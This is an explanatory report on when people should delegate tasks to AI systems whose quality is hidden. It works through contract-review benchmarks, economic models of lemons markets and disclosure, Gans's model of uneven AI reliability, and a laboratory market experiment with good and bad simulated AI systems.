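# Delegating to AI when its quality is hidden and the task is uncertain

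## What it means to hand a task to an AI of unknown quality

People now give AI systems work that they once did themselves or paid an expert to do, from drafting letters to reading medical scans and checking contracts. Whether this is a good idea depends on how good the system is and how hard the task is, and the person deciding often knows neither. Suppliers have test results and complaints that their customers never see. Many tasks also have no known correct answer to check against, so a user can act on a wrong answer for years without finding out. Economists have studied hidden quality since the 1970s, in markets for used cars, repairs and medical care. More recently, researchers in economics and human–computer interaction have run experiments on the same problem with AI. They have repeatedly found both that people rely on bad systems and that people decline good ones.

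For example, a company's only lawyer has to check a supplier's contract and is choosing between AI assistants. She does not know how good each assistant is, how hard this contract is, or how well she would do on her own.

Much of the evidence of quality that a buyer can find comes from sellers. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) ranks the company's own product above every general-purpose model in the test. But LegalOn gave each rival the whole contract and all the guidelines in a single pass, while its own product made about 21 separate checks. A lawyer who gave a general assistant the guidelines one at a time might see a smaller gap. A competing seller, Ivo (2026), had three attorneys score reviews of 19 contracts without knowing who had produced each review. A human lawyer scored 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's product 4.52 and Anthropic's Claude for Word 3.50. Ivo presents the test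 as independent, but Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) quotes Ivo's chief executive as saying "We designed this benchmark".

The difficulty of the contract is no easier to see. According to LegalOn, general models make mistakes when a guideline joins two conditions with "and", or when the contract lacks a sentence it should contain. The lawyer wants the check partly to find out whether this contract poses such a problem.

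She cannot take her own accuracy for granted either. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted a hidden contract term from the surrounding text. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time, while law students did only slightly better than lay readers. A student who assumed her training had made her nearly as accurate as the lawyers would have overestimated herself.

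### Adoption, consultation, delegation and reliance

Adoption is the decision to use a system at all, as when the company buys a licence. The lawyer decides separately how to use the assistant on each contract. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish consultation from delegation by who makes the decision. Someone who asks an AI for itinerary ideas and then edits or discards them is consulting it, while someone who accepts a suggested line of code unchanged is delegating. The lawyer consults the assistant if she reads its list of problem clauses and then goes through the contract herself, but she delegates if she approves the contract based on the list. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a lawyer in a hurry may only glance at the contract before approving it.

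*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), uses "delegation" more broadly, to mean transferring authority and responsibility as well as the task, often to AI agents that carry out long tasks and take actions in the world. The researchers single out reversibility as a feature of the task. For example, a person can still correct an email that an AI has drafted, but not one it has already sent.

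*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from what the person would have chosen alone. When the two would have chosen the same thing anyway, a match doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. If the lawyer and the assistant initially disagree about 20 clauses and she adopts the assistant's reading on 12, her reliance is 60%.

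### When delegation pays

Suppose a user is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average result. She should delegate when

*AI's chance of being right − cost of using and checking it > her own chance of being right*

with the cost expressed as a share of what a right answer is worth. The cost is net of the time she saves, so it can be negative. In Ivo's test the human lawyer needed about half an hour per contract and the software under three minutes. The rule also assumes that the AI's mistakes do no more damage than her own; where they do, she has to compare average payoffs instead of chances of being right. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, build the same comparison into a market experiment with 330 participants, treating what a person would earn alone as the price of using an AI.

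Contract drafting is similar to contract checking, and its reliability has been measured. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that, on 30 drafting tasks, human lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, the best lawyer 70%, and the best AI tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%. If a reliable draft is worth $300, an unreliable one is worth nothing, and the AI costs $20 to use and check, then delegating yields 0.733 × $300 − $20, or about $200 on average. A lawyer of average accuracy earns about $170 drafting alone, so she should delegate. The best lawyer earns $210 alone, so she should do her own drafting, even though the AI is reliable slightly more often.

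Both estimates in the rule can be wrong, and an error in either one can lead to either failure. The table uses the same stakes and adds a poor assistant that is right 40% of the time and yields $100.

| Lawyer | Mistaken belief | What she does | Failure | Average loss per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (56.7%) | "I am right 70% of the time" | Drafts alone | Under-reliance | $30 |
| Average (56.7%) | "The good AI is right 60% of the time" | Drafts alone | Under-reliance | $30 |
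| Best (70%) | "The good AI is right 85% of the time" | Delegates | Over-reliance | $10 |
| Best (70%) | "I am right 60% of the time" | Delegates | Over-reliance | $10 |
| Average (56.7%) | "The poor AI is right 73.3% of the time" | Delegates | Over-reliance | $70 |

A mistaken belief about an AI's accuracy does harm only if it changes the decision about whether to delegate. For example, an average lawyer who thinks the good AI is right 95% of the time is badly mistaken but still delegates correctly.

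The two failures also differ in how easily people notice them. A lawyer who accepts a bad draft may later be embarrassed by it, but one who never asks the AI for a draft won't find out that it would have been better. The missed benefit can be large. In Nyarko and Salinas's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen US law professors judged answers to students' questions about contract law in a blind comparison. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, against 12% of those by professors.

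Researchers disagree about how to count these failures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collects definitions from the literature in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. By that count, the average lawyer over-relies every time the good AI gives her a bad draft, even though she chose correctly given everything she could know. Guo and colleagues show how the count can mislead. In several experiments, people with an AI's help did better than they would have alone but worse than the AI by itself, which suggests that they followed it too little. The case-by-case count pointed to over-reliance instead, because most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice.

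Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and updates on it perfectly. A person over-relies if she follows the AI more often than this ideal user would, and under-relies if she follows it less often. They measure the harm as lost payoff, because the level of reliance makes no difference when neither the AI nor the person has any idea of the answer. They also distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. A lawyer might side with the assistant in the right share of disagreements and still lose by trusting it on leases, where it is weak, and overruling it on confidentiality agreements, where it is strong. This standard is a fairer test of a user's judgement than whether the answer turned out to be right, because she has to choose before she knows.

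### What the supplier knows and the user does not

Better information from the supplier could correct some of these beliefs. Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, as when a seller has run tests that it chose not to publish. Task uncertainty can remain even if the seller discloses everything it knows. For example, there may be nobody who knows how a court would read an unusual clause.

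Information asymmetry does harm through adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, buyers who cannot tell a good assistant from a bad one will pay only what the average one is worth to them, and makers of good systems who cannot cover their costs at that price leave the market, as George Akerlof argued in 1970 about used cars. Moral hazard arises when buyers cannot observe what the supplier does. The supplier might run a cheaper model than the one it advertised, or bill for more work than the system did. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that companies selling access to language models have a significant financial incentive to take advantage of what customers cannot verify, and that smaller providers have less reputation to lose by doing so.

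### Goods that buyers can judge before use, after use, or never

How much a seller can hide depends on when the buyer can judge quality. The economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods this way in 1970, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives everyday examples. Clothes are search goods, because a buyer can judge them by inspecting them in the shop. Wine is an experience good, because she learns its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repairs are the standard case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

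AI answers can be search, experience or credence goods. Computer code that must pass a test the user already has is close to a search good, since she can run the test before using the code. Tomašev and colleagues also place formal mathematical proofs among the easily checked tasks. A sales forecast is an experience good, because the user can compare it with actual sales once the quarter ends. A contract check is mostly a credence good, because a missed clause may matter only in a dispute that never happens. Polished wording is a poor guide to its quality. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) graded clauses written by lightweight language models on a five-level scale of legal risk and put 36.3% of them at the middle level, which covers ambiguous wording. Clauses with such faults often looked professionally drafted.

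The class also depends on the user. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a customer who can make the diagnosis herself may face no credence problem. An experienced contracts lawyer can judge an answer that her client has to take on faith, though judging it takes time.

Feedback can move a good from one class to another. In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter asked 1,263 people to estimate the number of dots in an image with an algorithm's advice, and found that people could not verify the algorithm's quality in this setting. A later version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), reports that participants' estimates improved when they were told the true number after each round, but not when they were told how the algorithm worked.

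Dulleck and Kerschbamer use the term more narrowly, for cases where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs and also sells it. This meaning suits AI advice well. Such a seller can cheat by undertreatment (a quick scan of a contract that needed close reading), overtreatment (an elaborate review of a routine form) or overcharging (a bill for an elaborate review after a quick scan). Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies this framework to language models that act as the expert.

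### Risk and ambiguity

Even a user who cannot tell one assistant from another may know something about the market. Suppose every assistant is either the good one or the poor one from the drafting example, and the average lawyer has to pick blind. She gains $30 per draft with a good assistant and loses $70 with a poor one, so a blind pick makes her money on average if poor assistants make up less than 30% of the market. If she knows that their share is 20%, she faces risk, meaning uncertainty with known probabilities, and under the rule she should delegate. If the share could be 10% or 60% for all she knows, she faces ambiguity.

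A strictly risk-neutral user can still make a best guess at the share of lemons and apply the rule to it. A user who dislikes unknown odds may turn down an assistant even when her best guess implies that she should use it. This looks like under-reliance to an observer who knows the true share, though she may have judged the assistant's accuracy correctly. Telling her the share could change her mind even if the systems stay the same. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants knew that the share of lemons among the ten systems on offer would stay constant, but not what it was. They could reduce this ambiguity only through experience and whatever labels they saw.

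### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists can use models to show that, under stated assumptions, hidden quality is enough to ruin a market even if everyone reasons perfectly. Finding out whether people reason that way requires experiments.

In the laboratory, researchers know the right answer, set the AI's accuracy and can measure how well each person does alone, which is everything the delegation rule requires. They can also isolate the effect of a label by randomly assigning who sees it. But these experiments are artificial. Biswas and colleagues deliberately studied only the choice between accepting the AI's output and acting independently, which leaves out the rewriting and repeated prompting of ordinary use. Biermann and colleagues trust their comparisons between groups more than the absolute level of reliance they observed, because that level depends heavily on the task.

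In an audit, an outside tester sends known tasks to services on sale and compares the results with what the supplier promised. This gives evidence about hidden quality and moral hazard, but not about whether customers notice. The sellers LegalOn and Ivo ran similar tests, but each designed a contest in which its own product competed.

Usage records show what people do with AI in real work, but they seldom show whether the AI was right or how the person would have done without it. Irlenbusch (2026) warns in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of the experimental literature, that we cannot tell from use alone whether people's reliance on AI is well judged. Field experiments provide part of the missing comparison by varying access or information in a real workplace, but their results may hold only for that organisation and its staff.

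Surveys record what people believe about AI and how much they say they trust it. Those beliefs matter because they are a direct input to the delegation rule, but Raees and Papangelis argue that answers about trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, a lawyer may distrust an AI assistant but use it because her employer requires it, while a colleague may trust it completely without ever having checked its work.

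## Economic models of hidden quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when every buyer estimates what a used car is worth without knowing its quality, and sellers react to the resulting price. His argument applies to AI systems with a few changes.

### How lemons drive out good systems

Suppose a good AI system is worth 100 a month to a buyer and a lemon is worth 20, and the buyer cannot tell them apart before paying. Let λ be the lemon density. A risk-neutral buyer will pay at most the average value of the systems on offer:

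*(1 − λ) × 100 + λ × 20 = 100 − 80λ*

A good supplier spends 70 a month on each customer, and a supplier of lemons spends 10. Buyers pay at most 100 − 80λ, where λ is the density of lemons, so good suppliers cover their costs only if λ is at most 0.375. At λ = 0.3, buyers pay up to 76 and everyone trades. At λ = 0.4, they pay at most 68, and the good suppliers leave. Only lemons remain on sale, so λ rises to 1 and the price falls to 20 or less. Each good system that leaves the market means a loss of 30, its value minus its cost.

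If good suppliers have different costs, they leave one at a time. The table starts with three lemons and seven good systems, whose suppliers have costs of 80, 75, 72, 68, 64, 60 and 50. In each row, the supplier with the highest cost drops out because the price is below that cost, and its exit lowers the price for the others.

| Good systems | Lemons | Lemon density λ | Most that buyers pay | Highest cost among good suppliers |
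|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.30 | 76 | 80 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 73 | 75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.38 | 70 | 72 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 66 | 68 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 60 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 52 | 60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 20 | none left |

The supplier with costs of 50 could have made a profit of 26 at the opening price of 76, but it fails only because other suppliers left before it.

In Akerlof's example, no cars are sold, even though each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every sale would benefit both sides. Owners sell at a given price only if their cars are worth less than that to them. If quality is spread evenly upwards from zero, the average car on offer at $1,000 is worth $500 to its owner and therefore $750 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price.

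Nobody in this model misjudges anything. Buyers know λ, pay what a system of unknown quality is worth on average, and never over-rely on a lemon. They still go without good systems that would have helped them, so a low rate of AI use doesn't prove that users underrate AI.

Mistaken beliefs about the lemon density λ can drive good suppliers out of the market or keep them in it. Suppose λ is 0.2, which makes a blind pick worth 84, but buyers believe it is 0.5 and offer only 60. The good suppliers leave, which confirms the buyers' pessimism. If buyers instead believe λ is 0.3 when it is 0.5, they pay up to 76 for systems worth 60 on average. Overpaying loses them money but keeps the good suppliers in business.

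### Where AI markets differ from used cars

The spiral depends on several assumptions: buyers cannot judge quality before paying, sellers cannot prove it and do not suffer later for hiding it, all systems sell at one price, and a good system costs its supplier more than a lemon is worth to a buyer. Most of these assumptions fail at least some of the time in AI markets.

Many suppliers offer free trials. Suppose half the assistants are lemons, and that, as in the drafting example, good assistants produce a reliable draft 73.3% of the time and lemons 40% of the time. The lawyer tries an assistant on ten drafts and buys it only if at least six are reliable. About 90% of good assistants pass, but only about 17% of lemons do. Among assistants that pass, the lemon density λ is about 0.16, so at the values above she would pay more than 85 for one, and a good supplier could stay in business. But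 the trial works only if she can judge the drafts. If she tried the assistant on contract checking instead, where she may never learn what it missed, λ would stay close to one half.

Repeat use gives suppliers a reason to keep quality up, because a disappointed customer can leave. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler, in which sellers maintain quality as long as they expect future prices to exceed the cost of serving a customer. For example, a supplier might save $10 by cutting quality for a month, then lose a customer who brings in $5 a month above costs. The supplier loses money overall if the customer would otherwise have stayed for more than two further months. If competition reduces the margin to 50 cents a month, that threshold rises to 20 months. The customer also has to notice the drop in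 quality, which is harder when a supplier can change the model behind a product without announcing it.

Akerlof listed brand names among the institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, along with guarantees, chains and professional licences. Customers disappointed by one product can retaliate by no longer buying anything from that brand. He observed that American chain restaurants cluster along highways, where few customers are local. The chain serves a better hamburger than the average local restaurant, but someone who knows the area can usually find a better one. Similarly, a lawyer who knows nothing about the market for AI assistants may be sensible to choose a well-known general one, while a specialist who has tested several may prefer a smaller product. Akerlof also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power in few hands.

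The effect of falling prices depends on why they fall. A good supplier with costs of *c* leaves the market when the share of lemons, λ, exceeds (100 − *c*)/80. If its costs fall from 70 to 40, that limit rises from 0.375 to 0.75, and if they fall below 20, the supplier stays whatever the share of lemons. Cheaper computing therefore helps keep good systems on the market. If prices fall because of competition while costs stay the same, suppliers earn less from each loyal customer and have less reason to protect their reputations.

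The owner of a good car can keep driving it if the price is too low, but an AI developer has already spent much of its money by the time it sets a price. It may keep selling at a price that covers only its running costs, then decide not to build a successor. In AI the spiral might therefore appear as weak investment in quality that customers cannot see, without any supplier visibly leaving the market. A complete collapse seems unlikely for popular assistants whose work users can check, but more plausible for small suppliers' specialist tools whose mistakes rarely come to light.

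### Why good sellers might reveal their quality

If good suppliers in Akerlof's market can prove their quality cheaply, the spiral runs in reverse. Suppose the values of systems are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and any supplier can publish a test that buyers trust. Buyers initially pay 50, the average value, for a system with no test result, so every supplier above 50 publishes. The remaining systems are worth 25 on average, so every supplier above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain from publishing. Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, works through the same steps with paintings and calls the result roughly the inverse of Akerlof's, because good products now drag down the price of bad ones.

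In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argues that even a monopolist cannot avoid this pressure, though it has no better rival to be compared with. He imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says nothing about the number, a rational customer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. If the seller promises at least six, the customer infers that there are exactly six, so the seller can do no better than state the true number.

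In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who knows several facts about a product, which he can conceal but not misstate. Buyers assume that anything he holds back is unfavourable, so he reports everything.

By this argument, the lawyer can treat missing test results as bad news, but she first has to check that its conditions hold. Claims must be true and easy to verify, and buyers must know that the supplier has the information and be able to understand all of it.

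*Verification costs money.* Suppose an independent audit costs the supplier 10 per customer. A supplier whose system is worth 20 has 10 left after paying for the audit, which is also the average value of systems worth less than 20. Suppliers above 20 therefore buy the audit, and those below 20 stay silent. If the audit costs 40, every supplier below 80 stays silent, and a buyer learns much less from silence. A small supplier spreads the price of an audit over fewer customers, so its silence is weaker evidence of poor quality than a large supplier's.

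*Buyers may not know whether the supplier has run the test.* Suppose half of the suppliers have no result to publish. Buyers cannot distinguish them from suppliers that are hiding a bad result, so they pay the average value across both groups. If values again range evenly from 0 to 100, this average is about 41, and any supplier whose tests put its system below 41 gains by not publishing. A buyer who assumes the worst about every supplier that publishes nothing would reject many decent, untested systems.

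*Buyers can absorb only some of the facts.* Milgrom shows that if a salesman can convey only a limited number of facts, he reports the most favourable ones. For example, if an AI assistant's scores on 20 tests are spread evenly from 40 to 80, they average 60, but the best three average 78. In Milgrom's model the buyer isn't fooled, because she knows how many facts exist and assumes that the hidden ones are no better than the worst she has seen. A buyer who thinks the supplier ran only three tests would badly overrate the assistant.

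The self-published benchmarks from LegalOn and Ivo are consistent with selective disclosure but don't prove it, because a supplier with a better product would publish such a test too.

Evidence from other markets also suggests that voluntary disclosure is incomplete. Erlei and colleagues review studies of nutrition labels in which makers of healthier products disclosed voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often did not, while compulsory labels shifted demand. Prominent hygiene grades likewise moved customers towards cleaner restaurants. Public report cards for healthcare providers informed patients' choices but also led providers to select whom they treated, and rules that rank AI systems by a published score could create a similar problem. Food and restaurants are also easier to grade than legal advice.

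Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is too hard to verify. A car buyer cannot inspect the workmanship but can easily see when the car breaks down, and a seller who refuses to guarantee against breakdowns reveals that he thinks the car is poor. A supplier of contract reviews could similarly promise to pay for losses from clauses its system missed. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality. The chance of a loss from a missed clause also depends on how carefully the lawyer read the contract herself, and the loss may come years later.

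### When quality varies within one system

In these models, each system has a single quality, which honest disclosure could reveal. But an assistant may be excellent on confidentiality agreements and poor on leases, and even its supplier may not know exactly where it fails. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies a user who knows such a system only by its general reputation.

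Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points on the line, which he calls knowledge points, and between them it makes the best estimate it can from the answers on either side. He uses λ for the density of knowledge points, but this report uses ρ because λ already stands for lemon density.

How far the AI's estimates go wrong depends on how the correct answers change along the line. Gans assumes that they follow Brownian motion, a random path whose expected squared change between two points equals the distance between them. At a distance *d* into a gap of length *X*, the AI's expected squared error is then

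*error = d(X − d) / X*

The error in a gap of *X* metres is zero at both ends, rises to *X*/4 in the middle and averages *X*/6. The average is 0.33 for a gap of 2 metres and 1.33 for a gap of 8 metres.

Gans compares the line of tasks to a bridge and the knowledge points to its pylons. If the spans between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the time on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Likewise, a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line encounters the long gaps between the AI's knowledge points more often than their share of all gaps would suggest.

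### When to adopt an AI without seeing where it fails

Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and the value of managing without the AI at 0. Using the AI on a task is worth

*1 − error / q*

where *q* is the user's tolerance for error, the level at which the AI stops being any better than the alternative. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, as in a first draft for internal use, and low when they are costly.

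A blind user, who cannot see the AI's reliability on each task, has to decide using the average error. In Gans's main case the knowledge points form a Poisson process, which means that they fall at random and independently of one another. The average gap is then 1/ρ. From a randomly chosen task, however, the next knowledge point is on average 1/ρ away in each direction, so the gap around the task averages 2/ρ. Dividing by 6 gives an average error of 1/(3ρ), and the average value of using the AI is

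*1 − 1 / (3ρq)*

A blind user should adopt the AI when this is at least zero, that is, when 3ρq is at least 1. If knowledge points are 5 metres apart on average, ρ is 0.2 and she needs a tolerance q of at least 1.67.

A benchmark that takes one question from each gap would measure an average error of 1/(6ρ), half of what users experience. A company that trusted this benchmark would adopt the AI at any tolerance above 0.83, and between 0.83 and 1.67 its staff would lose by following the AI on every task. Gans argues that many published benchmarks resemble this one because they give every subject equal weight, regardless of how often people ask about it. He adds that a worker who saves effort by delegating will sometimes delegate when her employer would rather she did not. Both effects lead to over-reliance even though everyone involved reads the evidence correctly from their own point of view.

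### The value of seeing local reliability

A user on the bridge with a tolerance of 1 should not use the AI for every task. Her average error would be 6.8/6, or 1.13, so blind use is worth −0.13 per task. If she can tell short spans from long ones, she can use the AI only on the short spans, where the average error is 0.33. Those spans cover a fifth of her tasks, so this policy is worth 0.2 × (1 − 0.33), or +0.13 per task. If she can see the exact error on each task, she can also use the AI in the first 1.17 metres at either end of a long span, where the error is within her tolerance. This raises the value to about 0.24 per task.

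The same reasoning applies however poor the AI is on average, because some tasks always lie close to a knowledge point. A user who can identify those tasks gains something even when 3ρq is well below 1. With random gaps, Gans's formulas imply that the gain over the best blind policy peaks when 3ρq equals 1. At that point, a user who sees every error would delegate about 60% of her tasks and gain, per task, about a third of the value of a perfect answer. Flagging unreliable answers is therefore most useful when the AI is almost good enough to trust blindly, since a much worse AI leaves few safe tasks to find and a much better one leaves few dangerous tasks to avoid.

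### Why scaling leaves the unevenness

Developers improve AI systems by scaling, which means training them with more data and computing power. In Gans's model, scaling raises ρ. If the density of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the average error halves, so the user with a tolerance of 1 can now adopt the AI blind. But she still spends 80% of her time on the long spans, and the average span she experiences is still 1.36 times the engineer's figure. Some answers will therefore still be much worse than their neighbours, which could explain why users keep encountering surprising failures in systems whose average scores have improved.

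A developer that knows where the gaps are can reduce the unevenness. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and cuts the average experienced span from 6.8 to 3.6 metres. Adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span instead cuts that average only to 6.6 metres. A benchmark that weights each gap equally scores both changes the same, because the plain average is 3.3 metres either way.

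### Learning the map, and giving up on parts of it

Few AI systems reliably show how trustworthy each answer is, so users have to learn this from experience. In Gans's account, a user who checks an answer learns something about the AI's reliability on similar tasks but little about its reliability on very different ones. He starts with an ideal learner who always tests the AI where she is least sure of it. For large enough *t*, her greatest remaining uncertainty after *t* checks is at most proportional to γ/*t*, where γ is the most she could learn from *t* checks about the AI's reliability across all tasks.

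But γ also grows with *t*, and faster when tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes abruptly. For one standard class of moderately smooth maps, halving the bound takes about three times as many checks if tasks differ along one dimension, and about 32 times as many if they differ along eight. A clerk who uses one template for one kind of letter may learn quickly where the AI fails, while a lawyer with a varied practice may not. Gans calls the result a speed limit on mastery, but it only caps how much uncertainty can remain, so a user could learn faster than the formula implies. The result makes slow learning on complicated maps plausible but doesn't prove it.

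Most users cannot learn even this systematically, because it is risky to test the AI on real work where it may well fail. Gans considers a cautious user who delegates only tasks she is confident are safe, and so gets feedback only on those. Suppose the lawyer's assistant once misread several leases, and she has since used it only for confidentiality agreements. If the supplier then releases a version that handles leases well, she never gives it one, so she neither discovers nor benefits from the improvement. Gans calls this the abstention trap. She can under-rely on the AI indefinitely, although each of her decisions is reasonable given what she has seen.

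She could escape the trap if the assistant improved at tasks closer to her usual work. If she noticed that the new version was better at confidentiality agreements, she might try it on consultancy contracts, and then on others. The trap also depends on her having no other source of information, so a colleague could end it just by mentioning that the assistant now reads leases correctly.

Gans assumes in this part of the model that updates never make the AI worse at anything. If an update did make it worse at handling confidentiality agreements, the lawyer would rely on it too much for them because her map was out of date, at least until she noticed the errors.

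### How much depends on the assumptions

The 3 in the adoption threshold comes from the Poisson assumption, but the inspection paradox holds without it. For any pattern of gaps with a finite spread, the average experienced error is (1 + CV²)/(6ρ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. A blind user should then adopt the AI if 6ρ*q* is at least 1 + CV². CV is 1 in the Poisson case and 0 when the gaps are perfectly even, so even gaps require only half the density for the same tolerance. On the bridge CV is 0.6, which gives the factor of 1.36. If very long gaps are common enough, the average experienced error is infinite and no blind user should adopt the AI at any tolerance.

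The formula for error within a gap assumes that correct answers follow Brownian motion across tasks. If they changed more smoothly, error would grow differently with the length of the gap and the thresholds would move. Gans also notes that real tasks differ in many ways at once, so the gaps become regions. Users still land in large regions more often than in small ones, but the factor need not be 1 + CV².

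The assumption that tasks fall evenly along the line matters more. Developers tend to gather data on what people ask about, which could put the knowledge points where the tasks are. If four fifths of the walker's steps fell on the short spans, the average span she experienced would be 3.2 metres, well under the engineer's 5. A benchmark with equal weights would then make the AI look worse than most users find it. Gans mentions variable density as an extension but does not work it out. Usage data would therefore be needed to tell whether users meet an AI's weak spots more or less often than its test scores suggest.

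The payoff formula also assumes the user is risk-neutral about errors. Gans relaxes this assumption by letting large errors do disproportionate damage. Users with a low tolerance for error may then prefer an AI with a worse average but fewer extreme failures, while those with a high tolerance choose the one with the better average, so a ranking by average score cannot serve both groups.

### Predictions for experiments

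Akerlof's model predicts that buyers who know the lemon density λ, but see nothing else about the systems, will lower their offers by 8 for every 0.1 rise in λ, and that good sellers will leave abruptly once λ passes the limit set by their costs. Testing the second prediction requires sellers who are free to leave. The market built by Erlei and colleagues has a fixed share of lemons, so it can show how users react to a given λ but not whether their reactions raise it.

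The disclosure models predict that buyers will value a seller that discloses nothing at the bottom of the range if they know the seller has test results, and higher if it may have none. An experimenter could vary whether buyers know that the seller has results, then ask them to guess its quality. If their guesses are close to the overall average in both cases, bad sellers can hide by staying silent, and good sellers are under less pressure to disclose.

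An experimenter could test Gans's model by offering participants two AIs with the same average error on the tasks they will face, one whose error is even across tasks and one whose error is uneven. Risk-neutral participants who see only the average should be indifferent between the two. Participants who see the expected error on each task before deciding should prefer the uneven AI, as long as some of its errors exceed their tolerance, because they can keep its good answers and decline the rest.

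Testing for the abstention trap requires a longer experiment, in which the AI improves halfway through on tasks that participants have learned not to delegate. Participants who get feedback only on the tasks they delegate should keep withholding those tasks from the AI, while participants who also see how the AI would have done on the tasks they withheld should start delegating them again.

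## A laboratory market with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues built a small market for AI systems, varied the share of bad systems and the information on the label, and compared people's choices with the delegation rule.

### How the market worked

The researchers recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant made 30 yes-or-no decisions. Ten were about whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they then found out whether the answer was right. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about $0.10, whether it came from the participant or the AI.

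Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. One passage in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate instead, but that must be an error, because people who delegated a lot in markets full of lemons earned far less than people who did not.

The lemon density was 30%, 60% or 90%, and it stayed the same throughout a participant's session. The researchers replaced all ten systems after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

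Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others, under partial disclosure, could also see each system's test score, which was either about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the lemons. These lemons represent systems that do well on a benchmark but badly on real cases, for example because their training data was biased. Under full disclosure, participants also saw a rating of the training data, which identified every lemon.

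The researchers tested each lemon density on 50 participants without labels and 50 with partial disclosure. They tested full disclosure only at the 90% density and with only 30 people, because in theory almost everyone in that group should delegate every decision.

The outcome that Erlei and colleagues call AI adoption is closer to delegation, because participants already had the systems available and made a new choice for each decision.

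### What a high score should tell a buyer

If λ is again the lemon density, a share 1 − λ of the systems are good, and all of these have the high score. Another λ/3 are lemons with the high score. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is therefore

*(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λ/3)*

The probability that a high-scoring system is good is 0.875 at the 30% lemon density, 0.667 at 60% and 0.25 at 90%. Counting gives the same answer. At the 60% density, for example, four good systems and two lemons have high scores, so four of the six high-scoring systems are good. Only lemons get low scores.

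A participant needs to know λ, the density of lemons, to use the formula. With labels she could work it out from a single pool, because two thirds of lemons have low scores, so there are one and a half times as many lemons as low scores. This may be why the paper describes the density as observable under disclosure, even though the researchers never told participants its value. Without labels, participants could learn the density only by delegating and seeing the results.

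A good system earns an average of 0.9 × 30 = 27 coins per decision, and a lemon earns 4.5. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people answering alone would be right 55% of the time and earn 16.5 coins, the price of delegating. Choosing a high-scoring system at the 60% density should gain 0.667 × 27 + 0.333 × 4.5 − 16.5 = 3 coins. The table shows the expected gain per decision in each case.

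| Lemon density | No labels, random choice | High test score | Known good system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +3.75 | +7.69 | +10.5 |
| 60% | −3 | +3 | +10.5 |
| 90% | −9.75 | −6.38 | +10.5 |

The paper's table gives different figures in five of the seven cases the researchers tested, but the signs agree, so its predictions don't change. Its three figures for the 90% density would be correct if people answering alone were right 50% of the time.

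The labels matter most when 60% of the systems are lemons, because they turn delegation from a losing choice into a winning one. An average participant who can't see the labels should delegate if fewer than about 47% of systems are lemons. That threshold rises to about 72% when delegating to a high-scoring system.

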